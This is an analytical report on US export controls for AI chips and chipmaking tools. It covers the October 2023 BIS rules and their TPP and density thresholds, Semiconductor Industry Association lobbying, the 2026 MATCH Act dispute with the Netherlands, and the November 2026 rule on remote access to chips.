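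The most serious alternative to Nvidia was the Chinese company Huawei, which designed its own AI processors, called Ascend, but had needed a Chinese manufacturer since losing TSMC. In September 2023, the press reported that a new Huawei phone contained a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The Semiconductor Industry Association later cited these reports as evidence that China was advancing despite the controls. The reports showed that SMIC could make such a chip, but they were weak evidence that Huawei could replace Nvidia, because a phone chip is much smaller than a data centre processor and easier to produce without defects. Chinese buyers evidently doubted that Huawei could, since they spent much more with Nvidia over the following financial year.

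The evidence from late 2026 is more mixed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Nvidia had stopped selling its licensed H200 chips in China. If Beijing is keeping them out, it either thinks domestic chips are good enough or accepts worse ones for now to give Huawei and others a market. But Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese AI companies also use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. Chinese companies would have little reason to seek out these chips if domestic suppliers could offer enough of the same quality. Chips from Huawei and its Chinese competitors can therefore probably replace Nvidia's for some of the work that Chinese companies want to do, but not all of it.

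Allies affect this market mainly through chipmaking tools. FDD Action predicts that ending servicing, along with sales of the best DUV machines, could make the machines Huawei relies on obsolete within a few years. The forecast comes from a supporter of the bill, and "a few years" is vague. But if it is even roughly right, gaps in Dutch and Japanese tool controls have helped China build its replacements for American AI chips.

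### The government's reply

In its October 2023 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security shared part of SIA's concern, that unilateral controls create "an unlevel playing field" for American companies. It responded that it was keeping the controls as focused as possible. Narrower controls reduce the number of sales American companies lose, but they don't stop foreign rivals from picking up the sales that are lost.

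BIS also rejected a commenter's request to number the new control list entries in the series for unilateral American controls. It did so because it planned to submit the items to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists of sensitive goods. That plan was optimistic because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member. A smaller agreement among the countries that make the equipment was always more likely.

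One commenter concerned about designing out asked BIS to stop applying the foreign direct product rule to less sensitive items. BIS refused because low-level items can be useful at any level of technology. Another commenter requested the temporary licences in almost the same words as SIA. BIS replied that it was continuously reviewing the foreign direct product rules and would make changes in light of allied controls and any signs of designing out. It neither accepted nor rejected the request for licences, and it did not say how much designing out would be too much.

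Some companies complained that the October 2022 rule gave them too little time to prepare. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Although BIS was not discussing allies, this is a better argument for acting before they were ready. The Dutch controls took effect almost eleven months after the American rule, and if the United States had waited for them, China could have spent that time buying from American suppliers as well.

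By acting first, Washington may also have helped persuade the allies. A Dutch or Japanese minister can more easily ask companies to give up Chinese sales when American companies have already done so. Both governments followed within a year, though it is impossible to know whether they would have acted anyway. The risk of acting first is that allied companies gain Chinese customers in the meantime and then lobby harder to keep them. Even so, the order of events in 2023 weakens the case for SIA's July request, because a single reluctant ally could have delayed the controls indefinitely if Washington had waited for full coordination.

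### SIA's verdict in January 2024

In January 2024, when the Dutch and Japanese controls were already in force, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) wrote in comments on the October 2023 rules that the results of American diplomacy "fall well short of the rhetoric". It said that even allies with similar control lists had not adopted similar controls on end users and end uses. SIA concluded that the market open to American products was shrinking while the market open to foreign products grew.

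SIA's main figure, cited from Reuters, was that Chinese toolmakers had won 47.25% of the equipment tenders held by Chinese foundries from January to August 2023. SIA attributed their rise partly to American limits on servicing. Chinese makers of older chips, whom the rules did not target, were replacing American and other Western tools because they could no longer be sure of getting them repaired.

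SIA gave no earlier share for comparison, so the figure does not show how much the controls changed. It counts tenders rather than their value, and local firms may have won mostly the cheaper ones. China also had its own reasons for trying to become self-sufficient in chips. More importantly, a tender won by a Chinese company is not evidence that allies are undercutting Americans. If China is replacing Western tools because it fears losing access to them, allied controls would give it even more reason to do so.

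SIA's companion filing of the same day explains how controls can help Chinese suppliers grow. When controls cover only the most advanced products, a Chinese supplier must make huge investments to win a small market. Controls on less advanced products open a much larger market to it, and sales there can pay for those investments. This is a good argument for narrow controls, but it applies equally when every ally shares the controls. Coordination prevents Dutch and Japanese firms from taking American sales, but it may also speed up the growth of Chinese firms.

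### Pressure on allies in 2026

*Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Netherlands has tightened its controls several times since 2023. But many in Congress think allies still do too little. In April 2026 a bipartisan group introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. It would do this by expanding the foreign direct product rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

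The bill covers most of what SIA had found missing from allied controls. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the bill would stop sales and servicing of critical tools for advanced Chinese factories but let factories in China under American or allied control keep operating. It would restrict five Chinese firms, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT. Lawmakers have since softened it. Tom's Hardware reported that they dropped a blanket ban on one type of etching tool. Faisal wrote that companies such as ASML could now service restricted tools in China with American permission, whereas the earlier text banned this servicing outright.

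In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts complains that American tool restrictions are stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". SIA had cited the same imbalance as a reason to hold back new American controls and, if diplomacy failed, to grant licences. The MATCH Act's sponsors would remove the imbalance by restricting the allies' companies too, which SIA did not propose in 2023.

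The Dutch government objects to the method more than to controls as such. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the bill went "way too far" and that he would ask the American administration not to enforce it if it passed, Stan reported. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on Politico. EU trade chief Maroš Šefčovič said that European controls were effective and had "no leakage". That is hard to reconcile with FDD Action's account of hundreds of imported machines, unless he meant only that companies were obeying Europe's own rules.

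The companies most exposed to the bill also oppose it. Stanciuc reported that ASML got nearly a third of its revenue from China in 2025, and that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML, warned of a disproportionate burden on European firms. Both companies have an obvious interest in opposing the bill, but Dassen's warning is close to what SIA told BIS in 2024 about Chinese toolmakers.

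SIA's filings support both sides of the dispute. SIA asked BIS in 2023 to get allies to adopt matching end-use controls, and the bill would put far more pressure on allies to do this than diplomacy had. American toolmakers would gain if foreign competitors had to follow the same rules. But SIA also warned that the foreign direct product rule drives foreign companies to design their products without American technology, and the bill relies on that rule if allies refuse.

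Congress may settle the matter soon. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, signalled support for including a set of chip bills in the annual defence bill. Faisal reported that the MATCH Act was among them and that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach them, though both chambers still had to pass the defence bill. If the act becomes law and the Dutch still refuse to match the American controls, ASML will have a strong reason to remove American parts from its machines. How long the American controls keep working will then depend on how quickly ASML can do that.

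## What the October 2023 rules changed, and what they took from industry

On 17 October 2023, three months after SIA asked for a pause, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued three rules, which it summarised in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). One rule rewrote the limits on advanced chips. Another restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment controls from China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. The equipment rule also refined the limits on what Americans may do for advanced Chinese chip factories.

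The third rule added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, to the Entity List. Foundries, which make chips that other companies design, now needed a licence to send these organisations chips made with American technology, even from outside the United States. The US government had cut Huawei off from TSMC in much the same way. The Entity List additions took effect immediately, and most of the other changes took effect a month later.

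### How the chip rule measures a chip

Under the October 2022 rule, an AI chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its computing power and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. A company could avoid the licence requirement by slowing the interconnect without reducing the chip's computing power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the interconnect test from control entry 3A090. In the rule's preamble, BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the test, but the amended entry is what exporters must follow.

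The entry scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the formula doubles the count because manufacturers conventionally treat this as two operations. An exporter can therefore usually calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

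The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic silicon. BIS added it to stop buyers from getting around the limit with a larger number of smaller chips. Together, the two measures determine what an exporter must do before shipping to China.

| Type of chip | TPP and performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| For data centres | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
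| For data centres | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which may then require a licence |
| Not for data centres | TPP of 4,800 or more | Advance notice to BIS, which may then require a licence |
| Not for data centres | TPP below 4,800 | None under this entry |

### The A100, the A800 and the H20

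Officials privately told Nvidia in 2022 that its A100 and H100 chips needed licences, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia's replacement for the Chinese market, the A800, had the same computing power but a slower interconnect, so the 2022 rule did not cover it. Once BIS dropped the interconnect test, the A800 needed a licence too.

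The A100 also shows why BIS added performance density. Its silicon measures about 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6. If Nvidia had sold it to China as two chips, each with half the processing power and half the area, each would score 2,496, far below 4,800. But the density would still be about 6, so each would still need a licence. Even a third of an A100, scoring 1,664, would need one. The pieces would avoid the requirement only at a quarter of the size, and connecting four times as many chips is slower and more expensive than using whole ones.

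Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the notice requirement can begin. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 can also require notice, but only if its density is at least 3.2. The H20's piece of silicon is large, about 814 square millimetres, so its density is only about 2.9. Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence or even a notice until the government imposed a separate licence requirement in 2025.

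The new limits still greatly reduced the computing power available to Chinese buyers. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing power, whereas the version of the H100 that Nvidia adjusted for China under the 2022 rule kept nearly all of it. But TPP measures only arithmetic, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast memory and a fast interconnect, which are particularly useful for running a model after training. The rule therefore restricted training models more than running them.

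### Notices and the consumer exemption

BIS called the notice procedure License Exception Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter with a written purchase order notifies BIS before the first shipment, and BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a licence. Exporters can't use the procedure for military customers.

In its January 2024 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the notice requirement "effectively a new license requirement". That is largely fair, since an exporter has to wait for an answer and may be refused. SIA also complained that BIS had published the rule before building the filing system or settling how agencies would review notices. It suggested that BIS review a product and its buyer once and then accept reports after shipment.

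SIA was less convincing when it asked BIS to let exporters use the notice procedure for high-density data centre chips with a TPP below 4,800. SIA saw no security-based or other logical reason to exclude them. But BIS had argued in the rule that buyers could combine many such chips to match a restricted one, and SIA did not address that argument.

The consumer exemption addressed one of the Semiconductor Industry Association's earlier concerns. In January 2023, SIA had warned that fixed limits would cover more laptops, phones and cars as ordinary chips improved. BIS wrote that it added the exemption to keep the expanded controls from covering a growing number of chips outside data centres. But the exemption stops at a TPP of 4,800, so it only postpones the problem for the fastest gaming chips, which already needed a notice. SIA later asked for a further exemption for chips sold freely in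 shops and online.

### Chinese companies abroad

The 2023 rule also required a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another arms-embargoed country. Selling these chips to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Germany now required a licence, just as selling them to its parent in Shenzhen did. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres outside China.

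BIS extended the licence requirement to other countries that it thought might serve as transit points. SIA counted 45 countries in the affected groups. BIS applied a presumption of approval to sales to countries not under an arms embargo, unless the buyer belonged to a company from an embargoed country. For most buyers there, the requirement mainly let BIS see where chips were going.

SIA objected that "headquartered" was unclear and asked BIS to use the country under whose laws a company is organised. Exporters could have checked this easily, but it would have left a large gap in the rule, since the parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent, for instance, are legally Cayman Islands companies. BIS could have clarified the term without making the rule so easy to avoid, perhaps by publishing a list of covered companies.

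### Did industry get its consultation?

SIA's July request for consultation repeated a complaint from its January 2023 comments, which had asked BIS to return to "regular order" by publishing important rules as proposals first. SIA acknowledged that BIS had probably consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, before the October 2022 rule. But SIA understood that BIS had done so on a "highly irregular and compressed timeframe", and it thought the supply chains were too complex for the committees to handle alone.

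The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that early consultation can reduce unintended consequences, but said security had required it to act quickly in 2022. It also rejected the claim that it had abandoned an old practice. BIS said it had published many proposed rules during an earlier reform of export controls because they covered goods that were already controlled and so were less urgent. Before that reform, it had issued the vast majority of its rules without proposing them first.

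BIS consulted considerably more on the 2023 rules than it had in 2022. It had 43 sets of public comments on the earlier rule and had "engaged extensively" with its advisory committees on how to measure chips. Companies also got 30 days before most provisions took effect. But BIS again issued interim final rules, so the wider industry could comment on the new thresholds only afterwards.

The urgency argument is weaker for the second round, because BIS had a year to prepare it. Chinese buyers would have learned from a published proposal exactly which chips to stockpile, but the press had already reported in June that the A800 was a target. BIS could probably have shown a draft to more companies with little risk to security, though a long public comment period would have given buyers more time to stockpile.

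SIA also got part of the impact assessment it wanted. The Export Control Reform Act requires BIS to report to Congress each year on how controls affect American scientific and technological leadership, and SIA had asked to contribute formally. BIS promised to invite public comments for the next report. That would let companies report losses, but only after the controls causing them were in force.

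### Clearer rules with a wider reach

BIS disputed the claim that only a handful of experts could understand the 2022 rule, but it accepted several complaints about clarity. Commenters had pointed out that the old measure of computing power depended on the word "operations", which BIS had not defined and companies used in different ways. BIS agreed that the measure was ambiguous and replaced it with TPP, which comes with a formula and worked examples.

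BIS also dropped a catch-all that had covered any item elsewhere on the control list that matched the performance of a restricted chip or computer. Exporters had found it hard to apply, so BIS named nine control entries in which such items could appear and gave those items their own paragraphs. BIS wrote earlier guidance on Americans' activities into the regulations and excluded routine administrative and clerical work.

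The rules were still complicated. SIA found that some paragraphs in one of the nine entries appeared to be missing. Other entries refer exporters to a fourth note in 3A090, which has only three. SIA had also asked for a list of the Chinese factories covered by the controls, so that companies would not each have to investigate the same customers, and it was still asking for lists in 2024. BIS had added new "red flags", or warning signs. SIA thought one of them was helpful, but much less useful than names a company could load into its screening software.

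SIA got much less of what it wanted on scope. The nine named entries, the clerical exclusion and the consumer exemption narrowed the controls in places. But BIS wrote that the new thresholds "expand the scope of control", and the rules also covered more tools, countries and foreign subsidiaries. BIS described its controls as focused because they targeted military uses of advanced computing. SIA instead judged them by how many products and customers they affected, and by that standard the October 2023 rules were broader than the ones it had complained about in July.

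### Did lobbying delay or soften the rules?

The press had expected new rules as early as July, which is some reason to suspect a delay. But diplomacy with Beijing and U.S. allies, or answering dozens of comments on a complicated rule, could equally explain the three-month gap.

The final thresholds show little sign of softening. The rules restricted sales of Nvidia's A800 to China, as officials had planned. Fortune's *Semiconductor CEOs head to Washington to fight China chip sales restrictions* (2023) reported that the companies also feared the government would extend the limits to other classes of chips, which BIS then did.

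Cloud computing is a more likely example of industry influence. The October rules did not include the limits on cloud leasing reported in June, and BIS only asked for comments on the subject. Industry pressure may have contributed, but a cloud control was also legally and technically harder to write than a new chip threshold, and BIS said it was still evaluating how to approach it.

The evidence is more direct for a later round of controls, in December 2024. Two American officials told Stars and Stripes (2024) that toolmakers had run a well-funded campaign to relax planned controls on factories linked to Huawei, and that the Commerce Department had been receptive. The White House and the State, Energy and Defense departments resisted, and the relaxation failed. A third official said that lobbying "was not part of the interagency calculus".

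All three officials were anonymous, and the third may have meant only that lobbying did not affect the final decision. If the first two were right, persuading Commerce was not enough, because other departments could block a concession. This may help explain why the chief executives' meetings in July 2023 produced little visible change, although the officials were describing a different rule.

### SIA's response

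The Semiconductor Industry Association's (SIA) statement of 17 October 2023 was much milder than its July statement. SIA said it was evaluating the rules' impact and again recognised the need to protect national security. It also repeated its warning that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could drive foreign customers elsewhere, but it no longer called the controls ambiguous. It asked for better coordination with allies and did not ask BIS to suspend or withdraw the rules. As in October 2022, SIA was responding to rules it had only just received, so the milder wording is little evidence of approval.

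SIA's January 2024 comments were more critical, and they help explain what it had meant in July by controls that are "consistently applied". SIA asked BIS to license competing products evenly by fast-tracking competitors' applications for comparable products once one company gets a licence and, ideally, making the licences start on the same date. Manufacturers build a product around a particular chip and rarely switch suppliers, so a competitor whose licence arrives a few months later may have lost the customer permanently.

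SIA also asked for a public register of licensed products by category and key features, because without one companies could learn what BIS was approving only through rumours and market research. The request is reasonable, but BIS had already explained that the law requires it to withhold certain licensing information unless disclosure is in the national interest. Chinese buyers could also use a register to find out which products they could still get.

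SIA dropped its July request for a pause and instead asked BIS to propose rules before finalizing them "when possible" and to set up more ways to meet regularly with industry. It welcomed the Commerce Department's decision in November 2023 to revive an advisory subcommittee on export controls under the President's Export Council. SIA's new requests were smaller than July's and easier to grant, but they left BIS free to decide when a proposal was possible.

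### New controls in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule to limit exports of AI chips to most of the world. SIA protested, much as it had in July 2023, that the government was rushing out a major change without meaningful input from industry. Nvidia attacked the rule too, though a month earlier Huang had declined to criticise new controls on chipmaking equipment and software, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025). SIA's members do not all lose from the same rules, which may be one reason its statements stick to general principles such as keeping controls narrow and consulting industry. The Trump administration withdrew the January rule in May 2025.

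The new administration relied more on licences for particular chips. When it allowed H20 sales to China again, it also agreed to let AMD sell its MI308 there. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes concern in Congress about these approvals and about the president negotiating export control terms with Beijing. Some former officials also objected to exchanging national security decisions for trade concessions or government revenue. Approving comparable chips from two competitors is close to the even treatment SIA had requested in 2024. But when terms are negotiated privately, other companies have little idea what they could get approved, which is the problem SIA's proposed register was meant to solve.

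In 2023 a commenter warned BIS that Chinese users could get around the controls by renting computers in other countries. BIS shared the concern and asked the public how to respond. SIA answered most of BIS's questions in its January 2024 comments but expressly left that one out. It therefore passed up an early chance to influence the restrictions on remote access to chips that the government imposed in November 2026, which now affect its members' customers.

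According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rule requires a licence for advanced computing items used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The government thus controls the rental of computing power through the chips that the data centres need. The rule also restores licence requirements for the country groups covered in 2023 and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Many American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt.

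The government consulted less openly on the details than SIA had wanted. The rule was another interim final rule, and it took effect on 19 November, four days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it, with much less notice than most of the 2023 provisions. Morrison Foerster wrote that some of the changes were unexpected and would have major implications for many industries. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. SIA had spent years asking BIS to make better use of its technical advisory committees, but those committees give industry less influence when other parts of the government write the rule.
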